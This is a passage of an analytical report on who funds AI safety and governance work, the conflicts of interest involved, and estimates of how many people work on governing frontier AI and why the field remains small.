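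The tobacco industry's Council for Tobacco Research worked partly in this way. By 1986 it boasted of more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 papers, but most of the money funded research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Outsiders learned the motive only when lawsuits forced companies to release their files. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that technology companies have such a motive.

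Groups also reach different conclusions for reasons other than money. A free-market think tank, for example, might oppose an AI law regardless of its funders. Tran and colleagues cite a study of congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different US parties, which found that only 5% of the research papers these groups cited were cited by both sides.

A good test of whether funding influences researchers' conclusions would compare those who won grants with similar researchers who narrowly missed them. Some of the necessary records already exist. In one small 2026 round that Manifund describes, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 AI safety applications but only 33 were funded, leaving at least 58 endorsed projects without money. If companies kept and released such lists for their own grants, others could track whether the two groups' conclusions diverged.

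### The foundations behind think tanks and nonprofits

Outside universities, a handful of foundations pay for much of the research on frontier AI governance. Coefficient Giving, which also funded the Horizon fellows, is by far the largest. The table uses Manifund's estimates, many of them rough, of funding for AI safety as a whole. Much of that money goes to technical research, and the estimates don't separate out governance.

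| Funder | Source of money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
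| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | None | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
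| Four smaller funders | Various | $7 million | $33 million |
| Total | | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Coefficient's share of the total was 72% in 2025 and should be about 54% in 2026. The 2025 figure includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Without that fund, the share would be 67%. Some grants also appear twice because one funder passes money to another. The table understates how much of the funding depends on Moskovitz's fortune, since he is also paying for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

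Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives lower figures of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and training people for the field. Coefficient Giving expects more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August. Grantees may spend these commitments over several years, so the field's yearly budget will grow more slowly than the commitments.

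Other foundations are more concerned with who controls AI than with catastrophe. In October 2025, ten of them, including the MacArthur Foundation, pledged $500 million over five years to reduce developers' control over the technology (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025). Adding the pledge's average of $100 million a year to the 2026 total would lower Coefficient's share to about 51%.

Governments also fund research, but often jointly with companies. For example, the UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences.

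### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Much larger sums may come from those who own parts of the companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together have about $370 billion for philanthropy if both companies went public. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would add $370 million a year, nearly two-thirds of what the funders in the table gave in 2025.

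TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' share prices. If the shares crashed, donors would have less to spend on auditors just when the companies might be cutting corners to survive. This is a reasonable worry about the future, but it exaggerates how much funding depends on AI shares today, because Coefficient still gets most of its money from a Facebook fortune. Donors could also reduce the risk by selling their shares early and holding other assets.

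The OpenAI Foundation has a more immediate conflict of interest. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its programme that pays for research on the safety of AI models. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants from this programme. It had not published a list of the grants by November, so outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI's critics had received any.

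### Conflicts of interest in both directions

Groups that take company money may soften their criticism. The best evidence comes from comments on US rules, where nonprofits tend to echo their corporate donors, but it doesn't show whether the donations or the agreement came first. Evidence specific to AI is mostly anecdotal. In 2016 Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found the Partnership on AI to develop good practice with universities and campaigners. The human rights group Access Now later left, saying it had not seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes. This suggests that the partnership gave the companies respectability and got little in return, although other members stayed.

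Companies make the same argument when it helps them. Google once dismissed research by Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, which had a commercial interest in hurting Google, was funding it. Google was right that the funding was relevant, but it didn't by itself make the research wrong.

Critics say that groups funded by safety-minded donors may favour the companies those donors know or own. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's first large funding round. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the main channels for their giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

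Berger also told Smith that people trained at the nonprofits Coefficient funds could later work for regulators. This is a sensible way to build expertise, but it could also spread a few donors' views of which risks matter into government, as critics of the Horizon fellows feared.

Some of the donors' choices would clearly cost their own investments money. Tallinn's stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which would restrict Anthropic as well as other AI companies. Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, is harder to judge. OpenAI brought it in to help investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, even though an OpenAI supporter might be suspicious of a group whose main funder is so close to Anthropic.

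Funders can also discourage speech for reasons unrelated to any company. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its support from a researcher over public statements that it called contrary to its values. The fund may have had good reason, but other grantees will have noticed, and the field has so few large funders that a grantee who loses one has few others to turn to.

### Refusing money and publishing it

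The strictest safeguard is to refuse the money. Astralis takes none from major AI companies, their employees, or governments. This removes the most obvious conflicts, but a testing group that follows the same rule must still ask companies for access to their models. As employees donate more of the wealth from their shares, following the rule will also mean turning down more money.

Coefficient uses a narrower rule for its own investments. When it or Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, by default they give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they don't profit from policies they fund research on. The rule doesn't cover the personal holdings of other donors, who provide a growing part of the money Coefficient distributes. These donors supplied over $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025, according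 to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026).

Publishing a list of funders is easier and more common. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by an AI safety nonprofit, names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and a fund backed by the frontier companies' trade body among its main supporters. Such a list is much more useful with amounts, because a group that gets 60% of its budget from companies has much more to lose by annoying them than one that gets 2%. Coefficient publishes amounts, but its public database omits some of its largest AI grants, including one of $160 million.

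Disclosure also fails if nobody checks it. Of the papers that declared "no competing interests", 42% had industry ties. Journals could compare authors' statements with public grant records, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did by hand for 295 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla cite the view that disclosure only reveals a conflict, and that the real remedy is to keep industry and researchers apart. Separation seems right for money, which governments and foundations can replace, but it can't work for data that only the companies have. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give accredited researchers access to usage records, with legal protection for both sides, so that researchers could study a company without having to stay on good terms with it.

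## How many people work on governing frontier AI

Nobody has a reliable count of the people this money supports. The most often quoted figure comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimated that about 500 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on "non-technical AI safety" in September 2025, up from about 100 in 2022. One FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount of work split among part-timers. "Non-technical" means policy research, governance and campaigning, as opposed to research on the models themselves.

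### Recounting the list

McAleese listed organisations and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety, using team pages, LinkedIn and published work. McAleese called each final number "an intuitive guess". The post's text gives 49 organisations and 500 full-time equivalents, while its table lists 45 and 489. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses, but the total depends heavily on whom McAleese chose to include.

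| Who is counted | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the published table | 489 |
| Without the EU AI Office (50), UK AI Security Institute (25) and US testing centre (10) | 404 |
| Also without OpenAI (10) and Google DeepMind (10) | 384 |
| Also without groups labelled "advocacy" (79) | 305 |

So the 500 includes government staff, campaigners and some employees of the companies. By this list, a legislator who wants advice from outside government and the companies can ask at most 384 people. The last row is less certain because the labels are rough. For example, Encode, which sponsored California's SB 1047, is under "governance", while The Future Society, a policy nonprofit with 18 FTEs, is under "advocacy".

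More than half of the 45 organisations have eight FTEs or fewer. Of the 305 people in the last row, 105 work at four places: the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the forecasting group Epoch AI. A bad guess about any one of these four would noticeably change the total.

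### How fast the field has grown

McAleese gives a growth rate of about 30% a year, which doesn't match the headline numbers. Going from 100 to 500 in three years means growing about 71% a year. The 30% comes from fitting a straight line to the data for 2010 to 2025. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling and no single rate describes it well.

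The 71% is probably too high, because McAleese found more organisations the second time. The 2025 table includes 25 organisations founded by 2022, which account for 294 of its FTEs. If all of them had already been at their present size in 2022, the field would have grown from 294 to 489 FTEs, or only about 18% a year. That assumption is false, but McAleese's model also makes it. The model uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since it opened, so it counts ten governance staff at DeepMind in 2010.

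The true rate therefore probably lies between 18% and 71%. It is safer to say that 20 of the 45 organisations, with a total of 195 FTEs, did not exist before 2023. McAleese also found over 300 researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar, compared with 45 in 2022. That suggests rapid growth, but researchers can list an interest without spending much time on it.

### What the institutions report about themselves

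Some of the guesses can be compared with the organisations' own figures, most of which are more recent.

| Organisation | McAleese's non-technical entry | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 50 | Over 140 in all, 71 of them in the two units that deal with regulation and safety |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25, plus 50 on the technical list | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams |
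| US testing centre | 10 | None published; its budget would pay for roughly 20 to 35 people |
| GovAI | 40 | 40 at the end of 2025 |

The EU figure depends on which units of the European Commission's AI Office are counted. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had over 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office has six units, and data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* lists the others as covering areas such as robotics, health and AI for social good. Staff in those units mostly promote or coordinate AI. In August, the safety and regulation units together had 71 people, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The regulation unit also deals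 with AI other than frontier models, so the number of staff supervising frontier developers is probably nearer 40 than 71.

McAleese's guess of 50 was reasonable for September 2025. An opinion piece in European Business Review, written about half a year before the rules on general-purpose models took effect, counted around 85 staff in the EU AI Office, with only about 30 working on the AI Act. In May 2024, the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June (Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024)), but a year after opening it had just over 100. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

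Sources differ on the size of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute reports "100+" technical staff, not counting its other teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported roughly 100 employees in total, while the European Business Review piece had put the total at over 150 more than a year earlier. The newspaper may have been given the technical figure. Either way, McAleese's total of 75 looks too low today. Most of the error is probably in the technical count, so the entry of 25 for governance may be about right.

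The US centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), doesn't publish a headcount, but its budget gives a rough upper limit. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the centre to have more money, put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. It adds 10% for other costs, then 18% of that total for contractors and computing. At those rates, $15 million would pay for about 33 people, and the $10 million appropriation alone would pay for about 22.

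The real number could well be lower, since people have left the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials, which would be a serious loss for an office of this size. IFP thinks the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. By the same arithmetic, that would pay for about 185 people, which is close to Pour Demain's figure for Europe.

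Not everyone at CAISSI works towards more governance, either. Its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An employee who argues against a European testing rule works on AI policy, but it would be odd to count them towards Europe's capacity to check American companies.

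GovAI's entry exactly matches its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which lists 40 full-time staff in permanent and visiting positions at the end of the year, up from about 30 at the start. Only 17 of them are on the research team. The others run fellowships, recruit, manage the office or do similar work. If the same share held for all 305 people in the narrowest count, only about 130 would be researchers. The share is probably higher elsewhere, because GovAI has an unusually large training programme, but counting everyone at these organisations still overstates the number of people who can find the flaws in a safety framework.

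### Who is missing and who counts too much

The list mostly contains organisations that describe their work as AI safety or are well known in that community. It leaves out Americans for Responsible Innovation, Pour Demain, IFP and the Institute for Law and AI, which all work on frontier AI policy, and RAND, which does a good deal of AI policy research. It includes OpenAI's and DeepMind's policy teams but not Anthropic's.

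The count leaves out almost all civil servants outside the three testing and enforcement bodies. A lawyer in the European Commission's legal service, an aide to a California state senator and an official in New York's new AI oversight office may each have more effect on the law than a think-tank researcher, but a search for AI safety organisations would not find them. Many of these people also work on AI for only part of the year, so their work is hard to count in full-time equivalents.

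McAleese's table also omits most foreign testing institutes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts institutes similar to Britain's in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Eight missing institutes with ten people each would add 80 FTEs, more than the total for all the groups labelled "advocacy".

Academics are probably the largest omission. The list includes a few university centres, but a law professor who spends half her time on AI liability is counted only if she belongs to one of them. In a 2024 forum reply to Vaipan, McAleese suspected that the number of people working on AI safety had grown faster in universities than in new organisations. The list also covers Chinese institutions thinly. The governance table has four Chinese organisations with 35 FTEs, a small number for a country with several frontier developers and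 a large state research system. McAleese searched mostly through websites, and an English-speaking reader would miss many Chinese groups that way.

Other errors make the count too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to governing very advanced AI, which would cut its entry from 25 to about six. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 each, also study facial recognition, workplace surveillance and other subjects. Counting half of each would remove another 15. These corrections would reduce the count from 305 to about 270. McAleese also includes 15 people at Coefficient Giving, who mostly fund governance work rather than do it.

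The omissions are almost certainly larger. One commenter noticed that McAleese's 2025 post had raised its estimates for past years, and suggested that the current count of technical researchers might also need to rise by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from the new assumption about founding dates, so the revision is only weak evidence that the current count is too low. The same correction would raise the 305 to between 460 and 610. Adding the campaigners, everyone at the British institute, the EU's 71 and about 20 to 35 Americans gives a total of roughly 700 to 950. This total is a guess based on other guesses, and it leaves out most civil servants.

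There appears to be no comparable recount for 2026, and people who study hiring in the field were still asking for one in the spring. The available updates come from individual organisations and suggest moderate growth. GovAI, for example, had six more people joining in January 2026 and hoped to grow its research team by 25–50% during the year.

### Comparison with technical safety

McAleese used the same method to estimate that about 600 FTEs work on technical AI safety. This is the fairest available comparison with governance, because McAleese made both lists and probably made similar mistakes in each. Without the British institute and the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, the technical total is about 460, not much more than the 384 in governance.

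Even that gap depends on how organisations are classified. McAleese counts METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous behaviour, as technical. But outside testing is central to all three frontier AI bills before Congress, and a regulator would need the same skills. Counting their 50 FTEs as governance instead would make governance the larger group, at 434 to 410, so these figures can't settle which field is more neglected.

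### Comparison with the companies

Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That is roughly true of the 305 and of McAleese's estimate of the companies' own safety staff, but not of McAleese's total of 1,100.

OpenAI was planning to grow to 8,000 employees, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a post on an anonymous website. If it does, it will have about 21 employees for every person in the count of 384. This ratio gives a sense of how much faster a company can produce models, products and documents than outsiders can examine them. But it is a poor measure of political strength, because nearly all OpenAI employees write code, sell software or run data centres and never speak to an official.

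Numbers for the wider industry are even harder to use. CSET found about 1.6 million American job advertisements for AI development between 2010 and early 2026. Employers may advertise the same job several times, and many of the jobs involve ordinary business software, so dividing that figure by 305 would produce an alarming but almost meaningless ratio.

Lobbyists are a more natural comparison, because they do try to influence officials. The 3,570 federal lobbyists who reported work on AI or related subjects in 2025 outnumber the 305 by nearly twelve to one. But the lobbyist count includes anyone who mentioned AI even once, while McAleese tried to estimate full-time work. If the average lobbyist spent less than 8.5% of the year on frontier AI, which is quite possible, they would amount to fewer than 305 full-time equivalents.

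The lobbyists are also all in the United States, whereas many of the 305 are in Britain, continental Europe or China. An American senator's office is therefore likely to know many more AI lobbyists than independent specialists in frontier AI. The comparison can't show how many hours each side spends on a particular bill, which would matter more. Meeting records, like those members of the European Parliament must publish, would be better evidence than either headcount.

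### Governance and compliance

Many more people have "AI governance" in their job titles than any of these counts include. Most work in compliance. At a bank, for example, they might keep a register of the AI systems the bank uses, check whether its loan model discriminates, and make sure that suppliers' contracts meet the EU's rules. This work is useful and will grow as more laws take effect, but it involves applying rules that others wrote, usually to products built on another company's model. The people who do it normally have no say over whether OpenAI can release its next model.

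The EU's voluntary codes illustrate the difference in scale. The code for general-purpose models has 21 full signatories. The code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180, according to Politis. If each of those organisations had two people working on AI compliance, those people would outnumber the 305.

Frontier developers also have compliance staff, for whom the boundary is less clear. Someone at Anthropic who writes the safety framework that California requires is in practice deciding what the law will mean for the company. That work is frontier governance, but it isn't independent, so the recount excludes company staff.

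The outside auditors that the White House has told frontier developers to hire will be harder to classify, because the companies whose models they examine will pay them. Auditors who can publish a critical report without the client's permission would increase the number of people who can check what companies tell officials. Counting those who need permission, and are therefore closer to compliance staff, will make the field look more independent than it is.

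## Why the governance field remains small

Fewer than 1,000 people work on governing frontier AI, even by a generous count that includes campaigners and staff at the main government testing and enforcement bodies. Far more people want to do this work than have jobs doing it, so a lack of interest can't explain the field's size. Other proposed explanations are too few jobs, too little money, too few experienced staff, hiring by companies, restricted access to models, late political interest, and fear.

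### Many applicants and few posts

If the field is small because there are too few paid jobs, training programmes should be turning away good candidates, and people who finish them should be struggling to find lasting work. If it is small because there are too few good applicants, jobs should be going unfilled.

Most newcomers try to enter the field through fellowships, which pay them for a few months of supervised work. The table uses figures from GovAI, from *2025 Year in Review* (2025) by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and from *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) by MATS, a large AI safety fellowship.

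| Fellowship | Applications | Places or offers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.4% |
| GovAI, 2025 | 18,000 | 74 or 81 | 0.4–0.5% |
| IAPS, 2025 | over 5,600 | 29 | 0.5% |
| MATS policy and strategy, summer 2026 | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| MATS technical governance, summer 2026 | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| MATS, all tracks, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

GovAI's report gives two different figures for the number of fellows in 2025, 74 and 81, and the 2024 figure is calculated from the growth it reports. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post, also says that programmes have far more applicants than they can take. But an acceptance rate below 1% doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants were good, because the same person may apply to several programmes and some applicants have no realistic chance.

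The MATS data are more informative. Of the 445 people who chose the policy and strategy track, 201 reached the stage where mentors review applications. Mentors ranked 30 of them; 17 got offers and 13 went on a waiting list. Accepting everyone the mentors ranked would have raised the number of offers from 17 to 30, a large increase but still a small share of the 445 applicants. There may have been more good candidates, because a language model did most of the earlier screening and mentors may have stopped ranking once they had enough names. Applicants could also choose several tracks, so some of the 17 may be working on something other than policy and strategy.

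About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, though some of those jobs are at companies. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields. At the 60% rate, the 2025 fellows would fill 44 to 49 longer-term jobs, about 15% of the narrowest count of the field (305 people).

Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. Most do technical research, and perhaps several hundred are preparing for governance work. If 400 finished a governance fellowship and 60% found lasting work, the field would gain 240 people in a year. Nobody has reported growth that fast. Some of these fellows probably go to ministries, universities and companies that the narrow count leaves out, some attend more than one programme, and some don't find a post.

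More than half of one recent IAPS cohort extended their fellowships by four to 12 weeks, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. They may have wanted to finish a project, or they may have had no job to go to. Training is still expanding faster than employment. GovAI expects to host about 100 fellows in 2026, while its larger operations team should let it add up to 30 staff "over the coming years".

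A shortage of posts is therefore a good explanation for why there are so few junior researchers, but it doesn't explain why GovAI also reports urgent demand for non-researchers, such as communications staff and programme managers.

### Companies as employers

AI companies pay far more than governments do, so they could shrink the outside governance field by hiring its members. Some of GovAI's recent fellows and visiting researchers have gone to Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier companies' trade body. But among roughly 650 people who had taken part in nine AI safety and governance fellowships, only about 30 appeared to work at frontier companies outside the safety teams. The total share at frontier companies is higher, because this count excludes safety teams, the most likely destination.

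The companies' governance teams also seem too small to account for much of the shortage. McAleese listed about 20 governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined, compared with 384 people outside government and the companies. Even if Anthropic, which the list omitted, had 40, the three companies would have only about 60.

Losing a few senior people can still badly damage a field that has few of them. There seem to be no published figures on how many experienced staff leave for companies, so this part of the explanation rests on individual cases like those in the section on job moves.

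### Access to models and incidents

Outsiders can't test models they have no access to or study accidents they never hear about. If limited access keeps the field small, it should have many people analysing laws and few examining models. McAleese's figures roughly fit this, with 384 full-time equivalents in governance and 50 at the testing nonprofits METR and Apollo Research.

Britain's testing institute is much larger than the US centre. The difference in their budgets explains this better than access does, since both institutions depend on developers' voluntary cooperation.

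Access affects what existing staff can find out more than it affects the size of the field. In the 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of a think tank that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk complains that companies still rarely report incidents. California, New York and the EU now require developers to report serious incidents, but the reports go to officials, so a university researcher may never see them.

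Researchers can also get access by advising companies. GovAI received a growing number of requests for expert input in 2025, including from companies writing their safety policies. Advising lets outsiders improve a policy before it takes effect, but the company chooses whom to ask and can stop asking.

### Funders and limits on charity lobbying

With so few large funders, a group that loses one or two may have to close. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress to license frontier AI, closed after about two years because it ran out of money. A former employee's account, *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, says that donors who had eagerly given six-figure sums in 2024 mostly refused in 2025. It partly blames funders for expecting too much of advocacy groups and preferring research.

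According to the same account, the center also made serious mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two founding members left early. Other advocacy groups started without obvious funding problems, so this closure is weak evidence that funders reject good advocacy.

US tax law also pushes donors towards research. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity, but the law limits how much a charity can spend on lobbying. Under the formula that most charities may choose, the limit is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its work each year and a smaller share of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $3 million a year can therefore use 10% of it for lobbying, while one that spends $50 million can use only 2%.

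A group that wants to lobby more than a charity is allowed to can organise as a social welfare nonprofit, but its donors then lose the tax deduction. Private foundations face a tax penalty if they earmark grants for lobbying. Companies can lobby without limit, although they can't deduct the costs from their taxable income.

These limits help explain why US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, the ratio given in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The limits don't explain why there are so few researchers, because research and general briefings for officials usually don't count as lobbying. Environmental and civil rights charities have also grown large under the same rules.

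The former employee estimated that direct advocacy received between 1% and 15% of AI safety money. Someone familiar with the funding gave a best guess of 2.5%, which would be about $20 million of the $800 million total a year. These estimates are now out of date, because by June 2026 Public First Action alone had raised $80 million, much of it for political campaigns.

Funders expected to more than triple their spending on AI safety in 2026, so the coming year should give a better test of how much money matters. If money has been the main limit, the governance field should grow quickly once grantees have had time to hire. Something else is probably the main limit if the field grows by only 20% or so.

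### Too few senior people

A group with a large grant still needs people who can manage a team, run a campaign or spot a mistake in a junior colleague's work. No recent public survey of governance employers appears to show how many such jobs are vacant, so most of the evidence is testimony.

Organisations' actions are somewhat better evidence. GovAI and IAPS have both added fellowship tracks for people with experience in areas such as operations, events and government, using places that could have gone to researchers. Both groups apparently think this kind of experience is scarcer than research talent. The Center for AI Policy's hiring mistakes also show the risk of funding a group before it finds suitable staff.

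Newcomers have trouble gaining experience in AI safety advocacy. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* reports that most advocates in the field have at least ten years' experience and that there are few entry-level jobs. Funders want advocates they already trust, but it is hard to earn that trust without a job in advocacy.

The field's age may be enough to explain the shortage. By McAleese's original estimate, about 100 people worked on AI governance in 2022, so only about 100 can now have four years of full-time experience in it. If each of them supervised five newcomers, the field would have 600 people, which is close to existing estimates. The figure of five is an assumption, and the 2022 estimate was probably too low, but the calculation shows how a new field can stay small for years even if it has money and applicants.

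Experienced people can also come from elsewhere. One IAPS fellow had worked in national security and technology policy for more than two decades, most recently as a senior Army official. Senior fellows get $24,000 for three months, or $96,000 a year, so many people at that level would have to take a pay cut without knowing whether a permanent job would follow.

In government, a lack of money for salaries seems to matter more than a lack of interested offices. The Horizon Institute matches nearly 100% of its fellows with a host organisation, and most get several offers, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026). These figures are promotional, and offices will welcome skilled staff if someone else pays for them. But the figures suggest that some offices would employ more specialists if they had the money. There is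 too little evidence to say whether the same is true of universities.

### Political demand came late

The field may also be small because politicians only recently became interested in frontier AI. Nearly half of the organisations on McAleese's list were founded after ChatGPT appeared, which fits this explanation.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that 40 members of the current US Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control of AI by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. If a handful means three to five, the number doubled every 11 to 14 months on average. The paper's figure of about 5.5 months can't be true of the whole period, because a handful would have become several hundred. The growth is still fast, but more than 90% of members had not publicly discussed either subject.

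The essay also compares McAleese's 45 or so organisations with the 3,907 nongovernmental groups that the UN climate convention had admitted as observers by 2025. This exaggerates the gap, because many of those observers work mainly on other issues. A fairer comparison might be the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, about two-fifths of the climate figure. But few of those submissions were about the most capable models. Only 15 used the word "superintelligence", and about 7% raised loss of control in some form.

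Late demand convincingly explains why the field was tiny in 2022, but it is a weaker explanation for the field's size in 2026, when Congress has three frontier AI bills and the White House wants outside audits. Much of the delay now probably comes from the time it takes to fund jobs and train people for them.

### Fear and self-censorship

Critics of AI companies may fear lawsuits, lost funding or lost invitations. OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits are the best-documented example, but Encode, which received one, kept campaigning. Applications to GovAI also nearly doubled in 2025, though applying for a fellowship is much less risky than criticizing a company as a small group.

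*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives another account of people softening what they say. About ten civil society organisations made a joint submission to an international consultation. Most had signed a public call for "red lines" (limits on AI), but the submission named no specific risk because the organisations worried that officials might dismiss it. CeSIA, the think tank whose head wrote the essay, refused to sign and sent its own version. It had earlier removed a page about AI risks from its website to look more institutional, which the essay calls an error.

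These groups feared losing credibility with officials, and the essay doesn't suggest that any company threatened them. Self-censorship probably makes the field less blunt in public, but there is no good evidence that it makes the field smaller. People who stayed away out of fear would be hard to find, so the effect could be larger than the known cases suggest.

### Company influence, wealth and the subject's age

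Company influence is only one possible reason the governance field is small. Large AI companies can also outbid other employers, and the subject is too new to have many experienced specialists. GovAI's director writes that the most impressive AI systems were "more or less toys" when the organisation began ten years ago. Few people could have built a career in governing such systems, even without company influence.

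The clearest way companies could have kept the field small is by influencing legislation, because a law that requires regulators or auditors creates jobs in the field. In 2024 California dropped its planned Frontier Model Division after Anthropic asked it to. Companies may also have caused the removal of mandatory audits from SB 53, although the evidence for this is weak. By contrast, the EU passed its AI Act despite heavy lobbying and has hired people to enforce it.

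This explanation is much weaker for think tanks and university centres, which don't need a new law to hire. Donors who own shares in the companies even help fund some of them. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the US testing centre, which is hard to reconcile with a general plan to keep outside experts scarce.

Company influence has therefore probably reduced the number of regulators and auditors, at least in the United States, but there is little sign that it explains the small number of independent researchers. The best explanation for that is that a new subject attracted many applicants before it had enough paid posts or experienced managers. Companies make the shortage of experienced managers worse by hiring some of them, but they would have reason to do so even if they had no interest in policy.

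### Would more people make a difference?

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that more researchers would add little, because governments and companies already know of many cheap safety measures and don't use them. It recommends at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three. The essay acknowledges that its author runs an advocacy group and so has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is reasonable for measures such as incident reporting, which need enforcement more than further research. It is weaker for audits, because researchers still have to work out which tests would reveal a dangerous model.

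The essay's evidence also implies that advocacy needs many people. In experiments it cites, ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. Officials may be easier or harder to persuade, but if they are at all similar, each would need many conversations.

The Center for AI Policy's record suggests that such work is slow. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional aides, and offices accepted its edits to three draft bills, about one for every 135 meetings. The meetings also had other purposes, so this ratio doesn't capture everything they achieved. The center's director estimated that a typical aide has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, additional advocates would partly compete for that time unless they also made aides more interested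 in the subject.

Access and legal authority may matter more than either kind of staff. Doubling the staff of the US centre would not give it the European Commission's power to demand access to a model, so its evaluators could still test only what developers agreed to provide. But legal authority is of limited use without staff who can understand the thousands of pages of test results a regulator can demand.

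Even a regulator with both may not act. The EU's Digital Services Act gives the Commission strong powers over social media companies, but according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the Commission has barely used them. The essay suggests that the AI Act will plausibly also lead to no meaningful penalties unless AI risks become more prominent in politics.
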